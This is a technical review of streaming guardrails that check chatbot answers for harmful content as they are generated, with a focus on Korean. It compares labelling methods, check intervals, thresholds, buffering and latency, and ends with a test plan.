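F1 stays level under streaming, but false alarms on Kor Ethical QA rise from about 67 to 127 among 14,573 safe answers. That increase is still very small next to the 11,160 for the copy trained on complete answers.

The guardrail also handles text cut at points where its training examples were not cut. With a check every 50 characters, its F1 on Kor Ethical QA is 97.66 and its false positive rate is 1.41%. On KT's own set, Lee and colleagues report that checking every 50 characters raised F1 by 0.15 points over full text. The full-text score in that comparison, 98.17, comes from a version with a longer instruction. Compared with the 98.38 in their main results, F1 fell by 0.06 points, so it barely changed either way.

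Prefix fine-tuning made the guardrail more accurate, but it didn't make it flag unsafe answers any earlier. On Kor Ethical QA, the fine-tuned guardrail flags an unsafe answer after processing 56.6% of the text on average, compared with 54.3% before fine-tuning.

The original Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on the same prefixes, had a streamed F1 of 94.79 on Kor Ethical QA, three points below the combined guardrail. It missed 9.79% of the unsafe answers but flagged only 0.13% of the safe ones. On a realistic mix in which 1% of answers were unsafe, about 88% of its flags would be correct, compared with 53% for the combined guardrail. An operator who mainly wants to avoid interrupting harmless answers might therefore reasonably prefer the simpler Llama Guard 3. On KT's own set, however, the combined guardrail has fewer misses and fewer false alarms, and at the same 1% rate 46% of its flags would be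 correct, compared with 41% for Llama Guard 3.

Too little training is unlikely to explain these results. The copy trained on complete answers may have seen only the 10,099 originals, about a third as many examples as the other copy, but it was the better of the two at judging complete answers. The most likely remaining problem is that KT's own test set resembles the training data, because KT wrote both to fit its policy. The results on Kor Ethical QA are therefore better evidence.

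### Harmless answers with alarming words

On KT's 108 harmless answers, the copy trained on complete answers raised 10 false alarms on whole text and 79 on streamed text, so its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 26.9%. The copy trained on prefixes raised one false alarm on whole text and two on streamed text, where its accuracy was 98.1%.

These two copies may differ in more than the prefixes. Lee and colleagues had 904 other training examples from the same collection as the test answers, made up of helpful replies to harmless requests and needless refusals of such requests. They write that only the prefix-trained copy in this comparison was trained on these examples, but elsewhere they write that all their fine-tuning included them. If only the prefix-trained copy had them, this test can't show how much of the 71-point gap is due to the prefixes.

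The extra examples were complete texts, so they can't have taught the guardrail much about fragments. But they could have taught it that "burn" is often harmless, which would help with fragments too. Lee and colleagues placed these examples at the beginning and end of training to increase their effect. Training four copies of the guardrail, with and without prefixes and with and without the extra examples, would take little compute and show how much each contributed.

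The same doubt could apply to the copy trained on complete answers in the main tests. It seems unlikely that 904 examples explain a false positive rate of 79.50% on Kor Ethical QA, where the difficulty is mostly judging a speaker's attitude to a real harm.

### A fixed policy and a faster verdict

The original Llama Guard 3 follows the policy in its instructions, but the prefix-trained guardrail seems to have learned KT's policy in training. When Lee and colleagues removed the eleven categories and their descriptions from the instructions, full-text F1 on KT's own set rose slightly, from 98.17 to 98.38. They didn't test a different policy, but an operator who wanted one would probably have to relabel the prefixes and retrain the model.

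Shorter instructions and a one-token verdict save computing time. With 200 requests in progress on one H100 graphics processor, the fine-tuned guardrail handled 77.5 requests a second, compared with 51.1 for Llama Guard 3. Compressing the weights from 15 gigabytes to 5.4 changed full-text F1 by at most 0.04 points.

The published delays are shorter than a single user would experience. Lee and colleagues report an average latency of 12.9 milliseconds per request, but that is the average time between one completed request and the next, at 77.5 requests per second. If 200 requests were in progress throughout, each would have taken about 2.6 seconds. With ten in progress, the same calculation gives 0.12 seconds, which is short enough for a live stream.

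### Labels for single words

With prefix fine-tuning, the service still has to resubmit the whole text so far at each check. A guardrail that gives a verdict at every token avoids this, but its developers need labels for individual tokens.

Li and colleagues built a dataset called FineHarm for this purpose, with about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. To find the harmful words, they first compared how likely each word was under an uncensored model and under a safety-trained version of it. They also had a strong language model mark them. After checking the results by hand, they rejected both methods and instead labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence as harmful.

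The rule is crude. In a sentence that recommends poisoning a neighbour's dog, "neighbour" and "dog" get the same label as "poison". The rule labels about a third of the words in the harmful responses as harmful. It would also need to be adjusted somewhat for Korean, which attaches particles and endings directly to nouns and verbs.

To give the word-level verdicts some sense of the whole response, Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on two tasks together. One part scores each token, and a second part scores the complete response from its last token. A further term in the loss connects the two. If h is the probability that the response is harmful and m is the highest score of any token in it, the term is

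L = −log(1 − h + hm)

Suppose the model rates a response as harmful with h = 0.9. If no token scores above 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If one token scores 0.9, the loss is 0.09. This term therefore trains the model to give at least one token a high score in any response it rates as harmful. The term is zero whenever h is zero, so only the token labels discourage high token scores in a response the model rates as harmless. After training, Li and colleagues remove the part of the model that scores complete responses.

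The table gives macro F1 on the FineHarm test set. The first two columns are for ordinary classifiers trained on complete responses, and the third is for the monitor.

| Parameters | Trained on complete responses, judging complete responses | Trained on complete responses, judging growing responses | Monitor, judging growing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
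| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The monitor recovers nearly all of the lost performance at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, it beats the full-text classifier by almost five points, but that classifier did worse than the two smaller ones, so its training may have gone badly. Without the connecting term, the monitor scores one to five points lower but still beats the ordinary classifiers on growing text.

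All of these scores come from responses that Li and colleagues collected and labelled in the same way as the training data. The monitor also learned to respond to turning points, such as a "However" between a warning about poaching and instructions for it. A Korean version would have to learn different cues.

### Finding the first harmful token by trial continuations

For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen Team label the state of the response instead of the individual words. They first find the token at which an unsafe response becomes unsafe. Several language models continue the response from each token, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges each completed response. If it judges at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate for this point.

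Using continuations alone would often place the harm too early, because a language model may write something harmful after an innocent opening. The start of the harm is therefore the first candidate token at which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, also classifies the text so far as unsafe. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and all earlier ones are labeled safe.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has the broadest evidence on how a guardrail trained this way performs outside English. The first comparison uses three sets of responses in English and in Chinese translation. Scores are strict-mode F1 for the eight-billion-parameter versions, first for Gen on whole responses and then for Stream on growing ones.

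| Responses | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.6 → 85.9 | 87.1 → 85.9 |
| WildGuard's test | 78.9 → 77.0 | 77.7 → 77.2 |
| XSTest | 92.1 → 87.5 | 88.2 → 84.1 |

The loss depends much more on the test than on the language. It is largest on XSTest in both languages, probably because fragments of safe answers in that test often contain alarming words without the explanation. On four other English tests, the loss ranges from 0.4 points on responses that include the chatbot's reasoning to 5.9 on SafeRLHF.

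The second comparison uses PolyGuard's responses and adds the best score in the Qwen Team's tests among other developers' guardrails that read the whole response.

| Language | Best other guardrail, whole | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, whole | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, streamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.7 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| Arabic | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.0 |
| Spanish | 72.0 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
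| French | 72.8 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Japanese | 72.6 | 76.9 | 73.0 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 77.8 | 74.5 |
| Russian | 71.5 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| Eight others | 74.9 | 77.0 | 74.3 |

In seven of the nine named languages, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores higher on unfinished text than any of the other guardrails do on finished text, although its lead in Japanese and Korean is less than a point. An operator who switched to it from one of those guardrails could probably stream text without losing accuracy.

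The scores on prompts suggest that the larger losses in Japanese and Korean may come from model design and training rather than word order. Prompts arrive whole, and Qwen3Guard-Stream judges each one at its last token, so any difference from Gen must come from how the Qwen Team built and trained the two versions. On the RTP-LX prompts, the Stream version with eight billion parameters scores 10.6 points below Gen in Chinese, 7.4 below in Japanese, 7.2 below in Arabic and 3.1 below in Korean. It scores slightly above Gen in English, French, Spanish and Italian.

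The Stream version evidently works less well in several languages even when the text is complete. This weakness may explain some of its losses on Japanese and Korean responses, but it can't fully explain the losses on responses, since Chinese has the largest loss on prompts and one of the smallest on responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns that the Stream version may make more errors of both kinds in languages with little training data.

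### Training on forecasts

Instead of searching for the moment at which a response turns harmful, Kavumba and colleagues train StreamGuard to estimate how the response is likely to end. From a given prefix, four language models each write four continuations, and Qwen3Guard-Gen scores the 16 completed responses for harm. The training target is the average:

v = (o₁ + o₂ + … + o₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when StreamGuard's estimate is also 0.75. At the last token, the response is complete, so the target is its actual label.

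A simpler way to train a guardrail to anticipate harm is to give every prefix the label of the finished response. Kavumba and colleagues say Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained this way. They object that this labels an opening such as "The" unsafe whenever the rest of the response is harmful. Averaging over continuations avoids the problem because most responses that begin with "The" are harmless.

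StreamGuard has an average F1 of 81.9 on six English sets of responses, compared with 81.0 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model and 80.4 for the one of the same size as StreamGuard. On the 813 unsafe responses in Qwen3GuardTest, StreamGuard missed 4.9% and the Qwen model of the same size missed 7.9%. The two had almost the same false positive rate on XSTest's safe answers.

StreamGuard's lead in average F1 may partly come from training on data similar to the test sets. Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the training portions of three of the six sets, and a fourth, SafeRLHF, comes from the same research group as one of those three. On the other two, StreamGuard leads the same-size Qwen model by 2.4 points on XSTest and trails it by 1.7 on HarmBench. The lower miss rate is better evidence that forecasting helps, though most of those responses are harmful from the first sentence, so there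 is little to forecast.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time, compared with 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5. The forecasts would be too pessimistic for a chatbot that refuses more often than these models and too optimistic for one with weaker safety training.

Labeling every token of a 400-token response takes 6,400 continuations, at 16 per token. Kavumba and colleagues found that they could label the first token and then every eighth one, which takes about 800, with no loss in average F1. They attach each label to a piece of text rather than a token number, so they could also reuse the labels for models that split text into different tokens. A Gemma model with one billion parameters trained on the reused labels scored 81.3, compared with 80.2 for the Llama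 model of the same size. A Gemma model with 0.3 billion parameters scored 75.3 and flagged 11.6% of XSTest's safe answers.

A Korean developer could therefore use existing forecasts to train a guardrail built on a Korean language model. But the training text would still be English, so the guardrail would get no practice with unfinished Korean text.

### Using the internal states of another model

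The chatbot computes an internal state for every token it writes, and these states may contain signs of harm before the words do. *Kelp*, the guardrail that scored 0.80 on questions combining text with images, reads these states as the chatbot writes and tracks how the risk changes. It adds little computing time because the chatbot has already done most of the computation.

Kavumba and colleagues point out the drawbacks of this approach. The service needs access to the chatbot's internal states, which a company that rents a chatbot from another developer usually doesn't have. The detector is also tied to one version of one model, so a new version may require a new detector. But a chatbot that writes good Korean presumably has useful internal states for Korean, which a detector could use without a separate Korean guardrail. Nobody seems to have tested this on streamed Korean answers.

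NExT-Guard needs no new token labels because it reads features from inside an existing guardrail. It stopped responses close to the points that human annotators had marked. If the method were applied to a guardrail that handles Korean poorly, the features would probably be weak in Korean too.

A guardrail can also avoid the hardest fragments by checking only at the end of each sentence, as SentGuard does. This should suit Korean and Japanese, where the verb usually comes last. The guardrail would still need training on unfinished answers, because one sentence may name a harm and the next condemn it.

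### Which labels could a Korean developer use?

The published results for StreamGuard, NExT-Guard and the monitor by Li and colleagues cover English responses only, and *Kelp* was tested mainly in English. The streamed results for KT's prefix fine-tuning are in Korean only. Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 have results in many languages, but neither developer tested the same model on both whole and growing responses.

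Labels on individual words would be hard to transfer to another language because they depend on the grammar of the original sentence. A label that marks the first harmful sentence would usually survive translation. Developers can make forecasts without translation if they start with Korean answers, but they need models that can write fluent Korean continuations and a guardrail that can score them accurately. Qwen3Guard-Gen could probably do the scoring, since it judges complete Korean responses about as well as English ones.

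Forecasts would also work for the gambling sentence. The target for the shared opening would be low if most continuations add the word for "not", and would rise only if the models often recommend gambling. KT's labels could give much the same result, depending on how its labeller treated such openings.

Prefix fine-tuning is the obvious place to start for an operator with a limited budget. It took about 10,000 labelled Korean answers and needed no continuations, and on Kor Ethical QA it removed nearly all the false alarms that training on complete answers had caused. It is not yet known whether token labels or forecasts would do better in Korean. A developer could find out by training copies of one model on the same Korean answers, using a different kind of label for each copy.

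## How should the checking interval, threshold and buffer be chosen?

After picking a guardrail, an operator still has to decide how often it checks an answer, what probability triggers a flag, and how much text to hold back from the user. Settings that let users see less harmful text can cause more false alarms, longer waits or more computation. The settings also depend on one another. For example, more frequent checks raise more false alarms, but a higher threshold can remove some of them.

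### Checking every 50 characters instead of every 100

Lee and colleagues ran their Korean streaming tests with a check every 100 characters, then repeated them with a check every 50. The table shows both sets of scores on Kor Ethical QA.

| Guardrail | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.84 → 5.37 | 22.47 → 19.97 | 86.45 → 86.33 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on prefixes | 0.13 → 0.20 | 9.79 → 9.35 | 94.79 → 95.00 |
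| Kanana Safeguard | 69.69 → 77.38 | 0.47 → 0.34 | 73.94 → 71.94 |
| KT's combined guardrail, not fine-tuned | 4.72 → 13.04 | 5.78 → 4.42 | 94.72 → 91.63 |
| KT's combined guardrail, fine-tuned on prefixes | 0.87 → 1.41 | 3.49 → 3.24 | 97.79 → 97.66 |

Checking every 50 characters includes all the checks made every 100 characters, so it can only add flags. For Llama Guard 3, it added 364 correct flags and 514 false alarms. The combined guardrail did much worse before fine-tuning, with 198 more correct flags and 1,212 more false alarms. After prefix fine-tuning, the extra checks changed very little.

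Llama Guard 3's false positive rate almost triples, but its F1 barely changes and so doesn't reflect how much worse the model gets. If 1% of answers were unsafe, only 13% of its flags would be correct, down from 30%. On KT's own test set, its false positive rate rose more steeply, from 0.54% to 5.20%.

The main reason to check more often is to stop harmful text sooner, but Lee and colleagues don't report time to detect for the 50-character schedule. The gain is probably small. If harm begins at a random point between two checks and the guardrail recognises it at the next one, the chatbot writes another 50 characters on average with a 100-character interval and 25 with a 50-character interval, a saving of about 25 characters, or roughly one short Korean sentence.

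Results from *SentGuard* suggest that very frequent checks are risky for a guardrail trained on complete texts. Its developers ran several guardrails on growing responses and counted a false alarm if any prefix of a safe response was flagged. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged between 10% and 15% of the safe responses in four English test sets, and 59% in the developers' own set, where the responses include the chatbot's reasoning. SentGuard, which they trained on sentence-by-sentence prefixes, averaged 7.4% over all five sets.

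An operator using an unmodified guardrail should therefore start with 100 Korean characters or more. With a prefix-trained guardrail, the choice between 50 and 100 depends mostly on cost.

### How much meaning fits in an interval?

An interval that works in Korean can't be copied to another language, because 100 characters hold very different amounts of meaning in different scripts. The table shows the number of characters, including spaces, in three versions of the same gambling warning.

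| Language | Sentence | Characters | Position where "not" ends | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | You must not pay off your debts by gambling | 43 | 12 | 43 |
| Korean | 도박으로 빚을 갚으면 안 됩니다 | 17 | 13 | 43 |
| Chinese | 你不能靠赌博还债 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

At this length, 100 characters would hold about two English sentences, nearly six Korean ones or twelve Chinese ones. To match 100 Korean characters, an operator would need an interval of about 250 characters in English and 47 in Chinese. A single sentence gives only a rough ratio, so counting the characters in a few hundred translated answers would be better.

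A 100-character interval covers less content in English than in Chinese. At that interval, a guardrail would judge more fragments of each English answer, which tends to raise false alarms, while a Chinese answer could contain a complete set of instructions before the first check.

Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that splits text missing from its vocabulary into single bytes could turn the Korean sentence into 43 tokens. One with an entry for each of the sentence's five space-separated words would produce five. A 200-token interval could therefore hold anything from fewer than five such sentences to forty, though real tokenizers usually fall between these extremes.

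*Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B*, a model card from Istanbul's water and sewerage authority (İSKİ) for a compressed version of the guardrail, warns operators to send the guardrail the chatbot's text rather than its token IDs, because the guardrail has its own tokenizer. An operator who serves several languages could set the interval in characters for each language, or check at the end of each sentence, with a maximum length for long sentences.

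### KT's threshold results contradict its own stopping rule

Lee and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 on both Korean test sets. They report that full-text scores stay stable over a wide range, but that recall in streaming drops sharply once the threshold exceeds 0.5. They conclude that streaming guardrails are fragile and warn operators against raising the threshold carelessly.

This result isn't possible under their stopping rule, because the last check covers the complete answer. Streamed recall therefore can't fall below full-text recall at the same threshold. For example, if full-text recall is stable up to a threshold of 0.8, streamed recall must be at least as high over that range.

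The published curves may therefore measure something else. Lee and colleagues may have scored every prefix as a separate test item, which would produce many middling probabilities because many prefixes contain only the beginning of the harm.

A recording error would also explain why the drop begins at 0.5. Suppose the test stopped checking each answer at the first probability above 0.5 and saved only that number. An answer that scored 0.6 at 100 characters and would have scored 0.99 at 200 would be saved as 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, that answer would be counted as missed, although a guardrail checking a real stream would have continued and flagged it at 200 characters. Lee and colleagues could settle this by publishing the probability for every prefix.

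Raising the threshold lets through any answer whose highest probability falls below the new threshold. It can also delay a correct flag, as it does in this example. But these curves aren't good evidence that streaming makes a high threshold especially dangerous.

### Why 0.5 is an arbitrary threshold

A threshold of 0.5 looks neutral, but its meaning depends on the training data. KT's prefix-trained guardrail learned from nearly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prefixes. If its probabilities are accurate for that mix, the probability that the same text is unsafe in live traffic is

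q = πp / (πp + (1 − π)(1 − p))

where p is the guardrail's probability and π is the share of live texts that are unsafe. If that share is 1%, a text scored at 0.5 has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, and a text needs a score of 0.99 to have an even chance.

An operator would usually accept several false alarms to prevent one harmful answer. If a missed harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag any text with q above 1/21, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.83. A language model's probabilities are rarely accurate enough for this calculation to be reliable. But the calculation does show that a good threshold depends on the traffic and on how bad each kind of error is, so a developer can't choose one that suits every service.

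İSKİ's model card gives test results for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on 1,000 responses from BeaverTails. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists BeaverTails among its English datasets, so the test provides no evidence about other languages. The default rule picks the most probable of the three labels. The other rules flag a response if the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial" total at least the threshold.

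| Rule | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 79.7% | 10.3% | 91.2% | 85.0 |
| Combined probability at least 0.40 | 84.8% | about 16% | 86.1% | 85.4 |
| Combined probability at least 0.30 | 86.3% | 19.3% | 85.6% | 86.0 |
| Combined probability at least 0.20 | 87.9% | about 23% | 83.9% | 85.9 |

The rule with the best F1 has a threshold of 0.30. Compared with the default, it catches 38 more unsafe responses but raises 39 more false alarms. That trade-off looks reasonable in a test where 57% of the responses are unsafe, but would be poor in ordinary traffic. İSKİ points out that the safe responses in BeaverTails are unusually difficult and advises operators to measure false alarms on their own harmless traffic before lowering the threshold.

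İSKİ also judged only complete responses. It confirmed that reading a response token by token gives the same final label as reading it all at once, but it didn't test where the guardrail would have stopped a stream. Its sample code stops at the first token labelled unsafe, whereas the Qwen Team's rule waits for two in a row. The false positive rate in streaming could therefore be higher than any rate in the table.

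### Holding text back until the guardrail has checked it

A service can keep new text in a buffer and release it only after a check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes three main settings for checking streamed text in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. The chunk size is the number of new tokens in each check, and the context size is the number of earlier tokens that the guardrail rereads with them. The third setting, "stream_first", lets operators choose whether users see a chunk before or after the check.

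The table gives the default and NVIDIA's two example configurations. The last column assumes a chatbot that writes 40 tokens a second.

| Configuration | Chunk size | Context size | When users see the text | Time to write one chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | Before the check | 5 seconds |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | Before the check | 1.25 seconds |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | After the check | 7.5 seconds |

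Under the default, a user can read up to 200 tokens of harmful text before the guardrail checks any of it, and perhaps more while the check runs. Under the safety-first configuration, the user never sees the flagged chunk, but at this speed waits at least 7.5 seconds for the first words. With the same release rule, a smaller chunk of 50 tokens would shorten the wait to 1.25 seconds plus the time for the check.

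NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average wait for the first token of 0.55 with streaming and 3.68 without it, presumably in seconds, over 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test used the default settings, so users would have seen the text before it was checked. The figures therefore don't measure the wait when a service holds text back for checking.

NVIDIA's context setting also affects how much of the answer the guardrail judges at once. In the Korean tests, each check covered the whole answer so far, but under NeMo's default settings the second check covers only tokens 151 to 400, and the third only tokens 351 to 600. The guardrail might therefore judge step four of a poison recipe without the sentence that named the poison, or a quotation without the condemnation that preceded it.

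The rule that streaming can only add flags doesn't apply here either, because the last check doesn't cover the complete answer. KT's streamed scores therefore don't predict how a guardrail will perform in NeMo with these settings. An operator could also check the complete answer at the end to catch harm spread over several chunks, but the user may have read most of the answer by then.

### What the user sees when a stream is cut

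When a check fails, NeMo ends the stream and sends the operator's software an error message, such as "Blocked by self check output rails". If users see text before the check, the harmful words are already on the screen, and the operator's software has to either remove them or leave them there. If the service holds text back until it passes the check, the answer ends at the last approved chunk, which may be in the middle of a sentence.

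An ordinary user wouldn't understand the error message, so the software should replace it with an explanation in the user's own language. Where the text ends also matters. In the Korean warning, a cut just before 안 would leave only "if you pay off your debts by gambling" on the screen. Releasing text in complete sentences avoids this.

SentGuard's buffer lets the chatbot write the next sentence out of sight while the guardrail checks the current one. The developers replayed responses with an average of 160 tokens in 16 sentence chunks and assumed that each check takes 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds in total. When the checks overlap with writing, only the last one adds a delay, which is 36 milliseconds.

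This works as long as

time for one check < tokens in a chunk / tokens written per second

At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token sentence takes 62.5 milliseconds to generate, so a 36-millisecond check finishes before the next sentence is ready. At 320 tokens a second, the sentence takes only 31 milliseconds, less than the check, and the total delay in the simulation rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The 36-millisecond figure also leaves out the user's wait for the first complete sentence, which adds a quarter of a second at 40 tokens a second.

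A busy server could break the condition more easily than a fast chatbot. With 200 requests in progress, each check by KT's guardrail would take about 2.6 seconds. A chatbot writing 40 tokens a second would finish ten such sentences in that time, and the user would see long pauses. Operators should measure the delay at their busiest hour.

### What more frequent checks cost

If each check covers the whole answer so far, the total number of characters the guardrail reads for an answer of L characters, with a check every k characters, is

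L × (L / k + 1) / 2

If a guardrail rereads the answer from the start at each check, checking a 1,000-character answer every 100 characters means reading 5,500 characters in total. Checking every 50 characters raises the total to 10,500. Doubling the answer's length at the original interval nearly quadruples the 5,500, so long answers account for much of the reading. Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids this rereading.

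On a busy server, KT's prefix-trained guardrail handled about 50% more requests per second than Llama Guard 3. Lee and colleagues credit its one-token verdict, but its shorter instructions seem to have mattered more. With 100 requests in progress, both models processed almost the same number of tokens per second, but Llama Guard 3 processed about 504 tokens per request and KT's guardrail about 335.

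The one-token verdict seems to help more on a lightly loaded server. With ten requests in progress, KT's guardrail was twice as fast. Shorter requests would account for a gain of about 50%, and processing each token faster for another 34%.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, can also speed up checking, depending on the hardware. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, eight-bit weights raised the throughput of KT's guardrail from 28.7 to 45.9 requests a second with 200 in progress, and four-bit weights raised it to 41.7. On the much more powerful H100, quantisation made almost no difference under heavy load and reduced throughput by 14% to 18% with ten requests in progress.

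İSKİ's four-bit version of Qwen3Guard-Stream needs 2.67 gigabytes for its weights instead of 8.05, so it can run on the same graphics card as the chatbot. On 200 BeaverTails responses, its F1 was 84.3, compared with 83.3 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These tests don't rule out a loss of accuracy in streaming or in other languages. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of their compressed models only on complete answers. İSKİ tried 24 examples in English and Turkish, and a different four-bit format changed the label of one Turkish jailbreak from "unsafe" to "controversial". One example is weak evidence, but an operator should set the threshold after compressing the model and test it in the language the service uses.

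Stopping harmful answers early also saves a little computing. SentGuard saved between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the test set. If 1% of answers were unsafe, the saving would average fewer than five tokens per answer.

### A test plan for a Korean service

Suppose a company runs a Korean chatbot and wants to interrupt no more than 0.5% of harmless answers. At each check, its guardrail reads the whole answer so far and returns a probability. The company could choose its settings in five steps.

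1. **Collect harmless answers.** The company samples 6,000 answers from its own traffic, keeping the natural mix of subjects and lengths. It uses half to set the threshold and half to check it.
2. **Collect unsafe answers.** Korean speakers write sensitive questions, including some with slang and idioms, and gather 600 unsafe answers and 600 safe ones to the same questions. A third of each group is under 300 characters, a third between 300 and 1,000, and a third longer. The safe answers include refusals, condemnations and neutral explanations. Two people label each answer under the company's policy and mark the first harmful sentence.
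3. **Run the guardrail once.** It judges every answer at 50-character steps and at the end, and the company saves every probability without stopping at the first flag. The same run then gives results for intervals of 50, 100 and 200 characters at any threshold.
4. **Set a threshold for each interval.** For each of the first 3,000 harmless answers, the company finds the highest probability at any check. A limit of 0.5% allows 15 flags, so the threshold goes between the 15th and 16th highest values.
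5. **Check the result.** The company applies the thresholds to the other 3,000 harmless answers and to the labelled answers. It reports misses and false alarms separately for each length and type of answer.

The fourth step needs care because live traffic is never entirely harmless. If 1% of the 3,000 answers were unsafe, many of those roughly 30 answers would be among the highest-scoring. Leaving them in could set the threshold so high that the guardrail missed most harmful answers. Korean speakers should therefore read at least the 150 highest-scoring answers for each interval and remove the unsafe ones before the company sets the threshold.

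The results might look like these invented figures.

| Interval | Threshold | Unsafe answers missed | Average characters written between the start of harm and the flag | Checks for a 1,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 0.93 | 11% | 70 | 20 |
| 100 characters | 0.86 | 9% | 95 | 10 |
| 200 characters | 0.80 | 10% | 170 | 5 |

The shortest interval needs the highest threshold, because each extra check gives a harmless answer another chance to score highly. Here, users see 25 fewer characters before an answer is flagged than with the 100-character interval, but there are twice as many checks and no more harm is caught, so the company would probably choose 100 characters. If it held text back until each check, users wouldn't see the flagged text, and it could instead compare intervals by how long users wait for the first words.

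The false positive rate can also be much higher on long answers than it is overall. Suppose the guardrail flags 15 of the second 3,000 harmless answers, including six of the 300 longest. Its false positive rate would be 2% on those 300 and 0.33% on the rest. The company could use a higher threshold for later checks and measure how many more unsafe answers the guardrail misses.

Even with this many answers, the estimates are approximate. Fifteen false alarms in 3,000 answers are consistent with a true false-alarm rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%. If the guardrail misses 10% of the 200 unsafe answers in one length group, the true miss rate could be about four percentage points higher or lower. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the chatbot, the guardrail or its instructions, since any of these can shift the probabilities.
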